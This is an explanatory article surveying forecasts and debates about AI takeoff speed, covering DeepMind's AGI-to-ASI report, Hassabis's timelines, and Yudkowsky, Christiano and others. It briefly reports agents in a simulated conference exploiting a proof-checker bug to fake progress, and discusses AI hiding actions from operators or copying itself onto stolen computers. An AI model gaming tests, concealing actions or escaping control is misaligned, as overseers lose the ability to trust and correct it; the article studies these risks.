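In *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised, Google DeepMind researchers examine how AI might go from human level to superintelligence and what could slow it down. They set no target date like OpenAI's March 2028 and give no odds of an intelligence explosion. The company's executives have been more definite. Co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, and the company's chief strategy officer has called the industry's spending a bet on recursive self-improvement.

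Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence", or ASI, for a far more capable one. ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The gap between AGI and ASI is so large that takeoff could last years even if AI improved much faster than it does now.

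### Four routes to superintelligence

The most familiar route is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. It is the only route with a history that forecasters can extrapolate. Another route is a paradigm shift, such as a new kind of model or brain-like hardware, but nobody can say when one will come or what it will require.

AI might also become superintelligent as a group. Millions of human-level systems, organised like a company or a market, might outperform any human organisation. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management. But it is unclear how much near-identical copies gain from working together. Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of agents often benefit from working in parallel, but much less from specialising.

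The last route is recursive self-improvement. All four routes can run in parallel and speed each other up, but an intelligence explosion depends on self-improvement. AI could reach superintelligence by the other routes at a steadier pace, so someone who predicts superintelligence isn't necessarily predicting an explosion.

### Where "tenfold a year" comes from

Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the yearly growth in compute per dollar (1.5×), spending on chips (2.5×) and algorithmic efficiency (3×). The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The first two factors alone give 3.75, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs.

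If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase ten billion times. That is hard to believe, because spending would have to rise nearly 10,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues therefore also make an estimate that excludes growth in spending. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. A job that uses $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Today's AI abilities would become a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving, a prospect they call "Cognitive Industrialization".

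Every factor is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would double the total. A larger uncertainty is how effective compute translates into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth brings one step a year, and progress is steady. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold every year. They think the actual relationship could be anywhere between these two.

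A software intelligence explosion would have to make up for the lack of new chips. On a fixed stock of chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, so algorithms would have to improve slightly more than twice as fast as they do now to restore tenfold growth, and faster still to exceed it.

### Three forms of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of self-improvement, with names borrowed from human evolution. In "genetic" self-improvement, AI changes the design of AI, including its code, training methods and the chips it runs on. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for better programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips. People can't quickly rewrite their own genes, so this form could matter much more for AI than it has for human intelligence.

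"Memetic" self-improvement works through accumulated data and knowledge. When a model writes a proof, a software tool or a useful piece of reasoning, it can look that work up later, or its successor can learn from it in training. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go this way. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen without searching, then trained the network to choose those moves. The next search used the improved network, while the system's design stayed the same.

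Hassabis said in January that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, but he called the real world "way messier" than a game. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won.

The "cooperative" form works through the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. AI systems that specialise may do the same work with fewer resources, then use what they save to support more specialists. This differs from running more copies because the resources saved in each round make the next round possible. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether it will matter much for AI.

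The forms could also progress at different speeds. A new design may need a new training run before it helps anyone, whereas a model can use a new tool the same day. Knowledge can therefore build up quickly between generations of models, but a model's design still limits how much it can do with that knowledge.

### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop the rise from AGI to superintelligence, along with possible remedies. They consider how much each one matters an open question.

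Developers may run out of high-quality text to train on, by one estimate later this decade, and models trained naively on their own output can get worse. Developers can instead spend extra compute on improving a model's answers and train the next model on the best ones, or have models learn in simulations. If these methods work, the "data wall" would mainly make training more expensive rather than stop progress.

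Money, chips and electricity may also fall short. AI would have to bring in enough revenue to fund ever larger training runs, or become efficient enough to need fewer resources. This bottleneck matters more if progress depends on scaling than if it comes from better algorithms. Buying more chips also brings diminishing returns when the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

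Another possibility is that large neural networks trained with current methods can't reach AGI. They still make things up and follow malicious instructions hidden in text they read. These faults have lessened with each generation, so developers may be able to fix them by adding to the current methods. If not, AI below human level might still help researchers find a different method.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training people takes years, but a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, running 18 times as many AI researchers would cost no more than running the original number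 did a little over a year earlier. Their calculation includes growth in spending, which they admit it should not. Without it, the wait is still only about two years.

They conclude that the growing difficulty of research is "perhaps only a minor friction". This seems too quick for AI research in particular, because the argument covers only the thinking involved in research. The extra AI researchers would also need chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

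Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, proposed the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis. Today's models learn mostly from ideas people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on science from before Newton, for example, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI must get new concepts from the physical world, the need to run experiments would limit how fast it could improve itself.

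This thought experiment is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that the barrier exists. AI's recent proofs of hard theorems don't settle whether it does, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. Even if the barrier held for single models, large groups of them might get past human level, and models that learn by interacting with the world might overcome it directly.

Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible barriers to self-improvement, which requires some way to measure which changes help. Comparisons with people stop being useful once AI surpasses them, and capable agents find flaws in automated tests. In a simulated mathematics conference run by Paglieri and colleagues, agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some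 agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

The experimenters think these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheats or call for help. That makes AI monitors a promising remedy. But these agents could recognise the cheating, whereas if no agent noticed a flaw, the loop could keep raising its scores without improving its real abilities.

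The final bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, which might follow an accident or a public backlash. Competition between companies and countries discourages slowing down, and Genewein and colleagues call coordinated international rules "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for a coordinated slowdown, which makes it more plausible, though both companies are still competing.

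### "It cannot be ruled out"

Genewein and colleagues write that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI will keep improving faster and faster over the next few years. They also say it is possible that self-improvement "fizzles out relatively quickly", especially if developers can't improve their tests fast enough. Neither statement is a forecast, because both are compatible with a 5% or an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion.

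They come closer to a forecast when they ask where progress might stop. With low confidence, they think AI is more likely to plateau before AGI, or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to weak superintelligence, than to stop at exactly human level. Stopping there would require several of the bottlenecks to become hard limits at about the same point. This is a good argument against a plateau at human level, but it doesn't show that AI will reach that level or how quickly it would go further.

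The smooth path also assumes no intelligence explosion. They say an explosion "cannot be ruled out" either, and would make the transition "potentially quite rapid". They think the possibility of superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

Genewein and colleagues assume throughout that researchers will solve alignment well enough, which they stress is "by no means a given". They acknowledge that a company can't make much use of AI systems that do research if those systems are unsafe, so alignment failures could slow progress too.

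### Hassabis's moving date for AGI

Hassabis has been less sure about self-improvement than about AGI. In Davos in January 2026, he said it was "an unknown" whether the self-improvement loop could fully close, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. He thought that in messier fields, closing the loop might require AGI, and the need for physical hardware might limit the loop's speed. He also suggested that a slightly slower pace than he was predicting might be good for society, though it would require coordination.

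In May Hassabis ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He later explained that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in", so the remark was not necessarily a prediction of a fast takeoff (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In the same interview he described what he thought was happening more precisely, as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. This is researcher uplift, with people still part of the loop.

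Demis Hassabis brought forward his predicted dates for AGI during the year. In April he expected it in three to five years, and in June in two to three (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026, a Chinese news report). In October he expected it within three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

| 2026 | What Hassabis said about AGI | Dates implied |
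|---|---|---|
| January | Stood by a 50% chance by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years away" | About 2030, or 2031 to 2036 |
| April | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

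His two January answers are hard to reconcile, and Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The clearest shift came between May and October, when he brought his estimate forward by roughly a year. He says he is "updating nearer and nearer".

Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI than Genewein and colleagues do. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Genewein and colleagues discuss a version of it as a test for superintelligence. By the time AI could pass it, AI might have been doing most AI research for years, and much of a takeoff might already have happened. Hassabis's AGI date is therefore a poor guide to when he thinks a takeoff would begin.

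His best-known figure for speed is about social change rather than AI itself. According to 澎湃新闻, he said in June that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, so that a century of change would take a decade. Amodei has made almost the same comparison.

Hassabis also no longer runs the laboratory day to day. In August he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" (9to5Google, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, its former chief technology officer, took over the laboratory, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The October estimate is Hassabis's own, and the company has not adopted it as a target.

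### Capital spending as a bet on self-improvement

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a key part of the case for investing in AI, as Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. He said that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He thought it unwise to bet against self-improvement, because "the makings of RSI" already existed. But he warned of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenue never comes.

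This is stronger evidence of how valuable Sekhon thinks self-improvement would be than of how likely he thinks it is. If the payoff is large enough, a company can sensibly make a bet that will probably fail. He also compared self-improving AI to steam engines that helped build the next steam engines. Steam engines improved over more than a century, so the comparison fits gradual self-improvement better than an explosion.

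The Next Web reports that Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and that its free cash flow was negative for the first time, at about -$5.9 billion. But Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the quarter, and its backlog of orders exceeded $500 billion. Much of the new capacity will therefore serve paying customers whether or not AI ever improves itself.

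Microsoft and Meta are also raising their capital spending, but both need data centres for their existing products, so we can't tell from their budgets whether they share Sekhon's reasoning. Spending plans are weak evidence of whether a company expects AI research to be automated, and even weaker evidence of how fast it thinks progress would then be.

### Musk and the self-improvement start-ups

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, has said since January 2026 that the singularity has begun. That summer he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The remark doesn't include a date for automated AI research or a rate of progress. Software has been superhuman at chess for decades, so being superhuman at many things doesn't imply that a self-improvement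 loop has started. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all talk about the singularity but may not agree about takeoff speed.

Richard Socher, who founded the self-improvement start-up Recursive Superintelligence, argues that "AI is code, and AI can code". He told Axios in January that closing the self-improvement loop "in a correct way" could automate the scientific method. AI's ability to code makes the loop possible, but he leaves out the slow part, which is training a model to find out whether a code change helps. His claim about science depends on closing the loop correctly, so it is an aim rather than a forecast.

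Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up machine-learning research and scientific discovery and eventually automate them. Axios reported that the company plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of self-improvement "genetic". Investors can reasonably back such a company without expecting it to succeed, so its funding is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. Google is supplying money and computing power, which gives it a stake in recursive self-improvement even if Google DeepMind isn't the first to achieve it.

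## Safety organisations and the argument over sudden or gradual takeoff

Many of the arguments that AI companies now make about takeoff came from a few people outside the companies who worried about losing control of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that the jump could be sudden. Paul Christiano, who heads another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, argued that change would be gradual, though still very fast by economic standards. Sceptics doubt that AI can improve itself enough to sustain the process, or that society would change as quickly as AI did.

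### Hanson's doubts about a small team

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, a scenario they called "foom". MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

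The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

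Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a team's output feeds back into its own ability. Engelbart's tools may have saved his colleagues time but didn't make them cleverer, whereas a better AI would do the next round of research itself.

Hanson's objection is weaker today, because an AI company that can run thousands of automated researchers might produce the small insights itself. His argument that information leaks keep competitors close together holds up better, since AI companies still struggle to keep their methods secret. But leaks only stop one team from getting far ahead, and takeoff could be just as fast if every leading company has the same self-improving AI.

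### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reduced the problem to one of returns, meaning how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

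Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on *k*. The same is true of AI, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. The paper finds that growth can't head towards infinity unless the time for each cycle rapidly approaches zero.

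Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing work, so self-improvement soon levels off.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single AI matters much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
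- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion more likely, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to make those kinds of improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper.

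This is reasonable evidence against a fizzle, but we can infer little from it about *k* for today's AI. Nobody knows how hard it is to engineer a better model compared with evolving a better brain. Yudkowsky also pictured an AI that improved itself by editing its own program. Developers now get a better model mainly by training a new one, and those training runs slow the reaction even if *k* is above 1, as the late neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

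### What MIRI argues now

MIRI still expects AI to advance quickly beyond human level. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the risk of extinction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in artificial superintelligence", but don't say how quickly. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic and military ones. They were uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

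Those who expect AI to move quickly past human level point out that it has often done so before. Within a year, AI went from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best. But most decisions in AI research don't have a clear result like a win or loss in Go, so AI may take longer to pass human level in research.

MIRI's case for danger does not depend on a sudden takeoff. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building it would be lethal. The argument applies equally to a takeoff of ten days or ten years, as long as nobody learns in the meantime how to give AI the right goals.

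That last condition depends heavily on speed. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to test alignment methods on weaker systems, and governments more time for the "sufficiently aggressive policy response" that MIRI thinks could avert catastrophe. Someone who expects people to use that time well can accept most of MIRI's premises and still be much more hopeful.

Other safety organisations have campaigned without saying how fast they expect takeoff to be. The Center for AI Safety's best-known statement, which Bensinger and colleagues quote, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it contains no forecast. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026), describes recursive self-improvement as the companies' "fastest pathway" to superintelligence. It wants countries to ban superintelligence,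 by which it means autonomous AI that outperforms people across the board and can subvert the security forces of major countries. Even the fastest pathway could be slow, and ControlAI gives no date or rate of progress.

### Christiano's slightly worse system

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" starts from the idea that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The worse one would be almost as useful, so it would already have transformed the world when the better one arrived. He didn't think self-improvement would change this, because the worse AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this gradual pattern in the history of technology.

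Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that a worse system usually comes first, but denied that it has nearly as much effect as the better one that follows. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of our impact on the world. He also thought some abilities matter only above a threshold. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but one that can hide all of them might misbehave.

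Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution didn't select them for skill at science or technology, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so they should get useful systems well before superhuman ones. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced, by chance, a small change that made a brain much more general. If such changes exist, AI developers could find one by chance too. He sketched how self-improvement might lead to a sudden jump, but stressed that this was only one of several possible routes and that his view did not depend on it.

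Christiano's explanation fits the AI of the past few years better. Developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last, and customers have paid for the weaker ones. This doesn't rule out a threshold ahead, since no one would see it until AI crossed it.

### A test based on economic doublings

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At a more usual 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Even in 1955, world output grew by a little under 6%, according to figures quoted in the comments on *Hyperbolic growth*, a post about past doublings.

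The test is easy to check, but it measures the economy rather than AI. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do any human job and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from the same as people's to three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's output had grown from almost nothing to match people's, so the economy had already doubled once and the takeoff counts as slow.

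If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI would have added just 12.5% to the economy, so the takeoff would count as fast. The two curves are equally smooth and differ only in steepness.

Yudkowsky expects the slow-takeoff prediction to fail because laws and institutions will keep AI's effects out of the economic figures. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining wait is bureaucratic. In 2021 he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he was serious when he said AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

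Christiano is now much more alarmed about the short term. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 podcast interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over within the year nearer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI research itself, and he saw "very little chance" of a transition that looked smooth (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

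On this timing, Christiano's 2018 prediction seems unlikely to come true. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output first doubles within a year in 2029, the prediction requires output to have already doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. After two years of roughly 3% growth, output would have to grow about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028. The prediction could still come true if superintelligence took many years to affect the economy, but Christiano expected even weaker AI to have large effects. He has been broadly right that useful weaker systems come first. If superintelligence does arrive soon, Yudkowsky will have been closer to right about how little those systems change the economy before then.

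### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Many sceptics hold some version of the view that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more work, millions of genius-level AIs would achieve little more than one. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to the growth assumptions on similar grounds. He argues that an explosion requires rapid improvement to continue round after round, while good ideas get harder to find.

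Genewein and colleagues give the usual reply that a company can quickly add AI researchers. Adding them doesn't help if they lack compute for experiments, or if the returns to research fall faster than the workforce grows.

The futurist Ramez Naam quantifies the objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". In Yudkowsky's terms, this would put *k* at about 0.1 to 0.2. If Naam is even roughly right, correcting modest errors in his data would still not predict an explosion. He argues that impressive benchmark gains hide sharply diminishing returns, and that AI developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress, so better AI may be necessary just to keep it from slowing.

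Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio notes that METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, with "substantial uncertainty". But a single doubling could come from AI taking over routine work once, without each gain speeding up the next. Further doublings without a matching rise in compute or staff would be a much more serious problem for Naam's argument.

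Naam admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI, and he calls for better data. His estimate also rests on evidence from existing models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). If developers fix that weakness, the loop could become considerably stronger, though not necessarily five times stronger.

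A weak loop would still allow a lot of progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, thinks coding assistants could help bring a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. The speed does matter for safety, though, because people would have far less time to notice and correct mistakes if AI reached that point in a few months rather than over 14 years.

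### Institutions as the slowest part

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept more of the case for rapid progress. They consider advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to study recursive self-improvement. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Two of them made a similar argument a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet "normal".

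Like Anthropic, they cite slow clinical trials as an example. They treat this slowness as the start of the problem, and want researchers to ask how regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe. They therefore accept that the delays could shrink, and would like some of them to.

They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This tests automated research more directly than most benchmarks do, but the result applies only to the agents of the time, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with better ones.

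Yudkowsky agrees that institutions hold back the economic effects of AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion about danger, because an AI capable enough to get round the rules would not have to wait for approval. Regulators can delay a new drug or a driverless taxi because its maker wants to sell it legally. That would not work on an AI that had copied itself onto stolen computers. The restraining effect of institutions is therefore much stronger evidence that AI under human control will bring slow change than that AI outside human control will be safe.

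Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient so that its safety doesn't depend on alignment alone. Better computer security, for instance, would help against both criminals and misbehaving AI. How much it would help against a system much smarter than its defenders depends on how quickly such a system could arrive.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "fast"

Part of the dispute is over words, and two people could agree on every date but still disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. By his definitions, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably be moderate, and so would the six-year takeoff at the imaginary company Larkfield.

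A takeoff can be both gradual and fast. *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. If AI's ability roughly tripled every year on some scale, and society were transformed in the year it went from 66 to 200, people living through that year would experience a sudden change even though the rate of improvement had stayed the same.

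Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how quickly and how far it will go. This distinction helps clarify the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who share much of the AI companies' view of where AI is heading. Like them, Amodei expects social effects to lag behind the technology, so their disagreement with him is partly about how long society will take to catch up.

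Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined their terms the same way. Naam and Yudkowsky disagree about the returns to self-improvement. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful as a better one. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended research as readily as many forecasters assume. Experiments can help with all three, though tests on weaker models can't rule out a threshold that no model has reached.

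In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Both agreed that even Erdil's lower estimate was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

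## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Researchers have tried to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Naam by estimating the returns to AI research. Two researchers at Forethought think the returns are probably just high enough for progress to accelerate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", now expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, calls a software intelligence explosion plausible but uncertain, and some of its contributors are more sceptical. The estimates are so close to the threshold for acceleration that a modest change in one assumption can reverse the conclusion.

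### What r measures

The key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so 200 people add as much to it in one year as 100 people add in two. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) count software efficiency as having doubled after any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips.

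If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple to double efficiency. In general, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.

While people do the research, a company can increase the effort only by hiring. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before.

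If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. Suppose that the first takes six months:

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

With *r* at 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 79% as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into 29 months. The thirtieth would take about five hours and leave software a billion times as efficient as at the start. In practice, limits such as the time it takes to train each new model would slow the doublings long before then. Hardware also limits what software can do, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden therefore let *r* fall as software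 improves, until it reaches zero when efficiency hits a ceiling.

The table also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of software progress. In practice, the researchers would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling their number would speed up progress by only about 23%. They represent this with a second number, *p*, which they put at about 0.3. Each doubling then takes 2^(*p*(1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. With *p* at 0.3, the infinite series for *r* = 1.5 would take about seven and a half years instead of 29 months. *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *p* affects how sharply it does so.

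### Estimates close to the threshold

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the policy institute GovAI, uses figures equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and AI companies' staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. *r* would be higher if the companies had hired researchers more slowly than other staff.

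Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by a longer route. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and make five adjustments:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting.
- They lower it to 3, because a software intelligence explosion would have no growing supply of chips for experiments.
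- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy gains by adapting algorithms to ever larger sets of chips.
- They lower it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen before AI can take over the research.

The first adjustment depends on a judgement about how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a more capable one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, but with 1.7 their final estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

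Their range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. They spread probability evenly across this range on a log scale, which puts about 60% of it above 1. The 60% chance of acceleration therefore comes largely from where they centred the range and how wide they made it.

Tadepalli collects other published estimates, which are similarly spread out. They include estimates from work on computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), work on vision and language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025).

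| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly compute needed to run models at a fixed score | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
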